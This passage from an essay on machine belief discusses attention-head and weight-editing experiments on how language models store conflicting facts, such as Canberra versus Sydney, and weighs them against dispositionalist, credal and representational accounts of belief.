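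| Model | Changed answer, invented people | Changed answer, real subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84.0% | 40.9% |
| OPT 2.7B | 99.4% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 81.7% | 20.3% |

Amplifying the heads that supported only the losing answer worked even better, changing between 97% and nearly 100% of answers about the invented people and between 56% and 87% of those about real subjects. No small group of heads handled conflicts in general. Pham and colleagues therefore suggest that separate circuits may retrieve the competing answers and that the prompt determines which is stronger.

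This makes it plausible that a spread-out prediction can come from two stored answers, but the experiment can't establish it. Attention heads in the last layers carry an answer towards the output, and they could do so whether the weights encode two separate records or one record that points to both universities. The study didn't intervene on the MLP layers, where Meng and colleagues thought models look up facts. The weaker results for real subjects also suggest that facts found in many training texts don't separate as neatly as those in invented biographies.

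Erasing one of the answers from the weights would be a more direct test. If the model stores Canberra and Sydney separately, an edit should be able to remove its tendency to answer "Sydney" without changing Canberra's logit. If every edit that weakens that tendency also changes Canberra's logit, the model probably stores the two answers together.

### What each account needs from a location

If no stable location exists, a dispositionalist can still say that the model has the belief, because on that view the belief is the pattern of responses. But the dispositionalist would lack an explanation of why those responses go together. The editing results still matter to a dispositionalist because they describe dispositions. If an edited model says Sydney is Australia's capital but still books flights to Canberra for trips to the capital, it is at best a case of in-between believing, wherever the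 edit was made.

The credal view doesn't need a location either, since a credence could depend on the whole network. Even if credences must be in the weights, as Keeling and Street hold, each one needn't have separate weights. Two competing records would be a more serious problem for the view. A model with one uncertain record and a model with two conflicting records could both give Canberra half of the probability among the cities, but only the first would have something like moderate confidence. The second might strongly favour one city or the other if the prompt were worded differently, so its 0.50 would be a poor guide to how it would answer the next prompt.

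Whether a belief must have a location matters most for the representational view, although how much depends on the version. Schwitzgebel criticizes a version, in the spirit of Fodor, on which a representation is normally either present or absent and reasoning draws on specific representations and not others. If a model's weights encode facts in the overlapping way that Network A's do, this version implies that the model has few beliefs or none. A version that allows map-like representations is compatible with overlapping weights, but it still requires some state that stays the same across wordings. If the model computed the answer in an unrelated way each time, it would be hard to show that it uses any such state.

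An edit that worked like Henry's forgetting would be strong evidence for separate beliefs. The model would no longer name Canberra as Australia's capital, however the question was worded. It would also fail to answer the reversed question, draw conclusions about ambassadors or book the right flight. But it would still identify Canberra as a city in Australia and Paris as the capital of France. If researchers could do this for most facts, and could predict from a trace which weights to change, they would have found the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues admitted would undermine their argument. But if removing one capital always damaged the model's answers about others, the map would be the better comparison.
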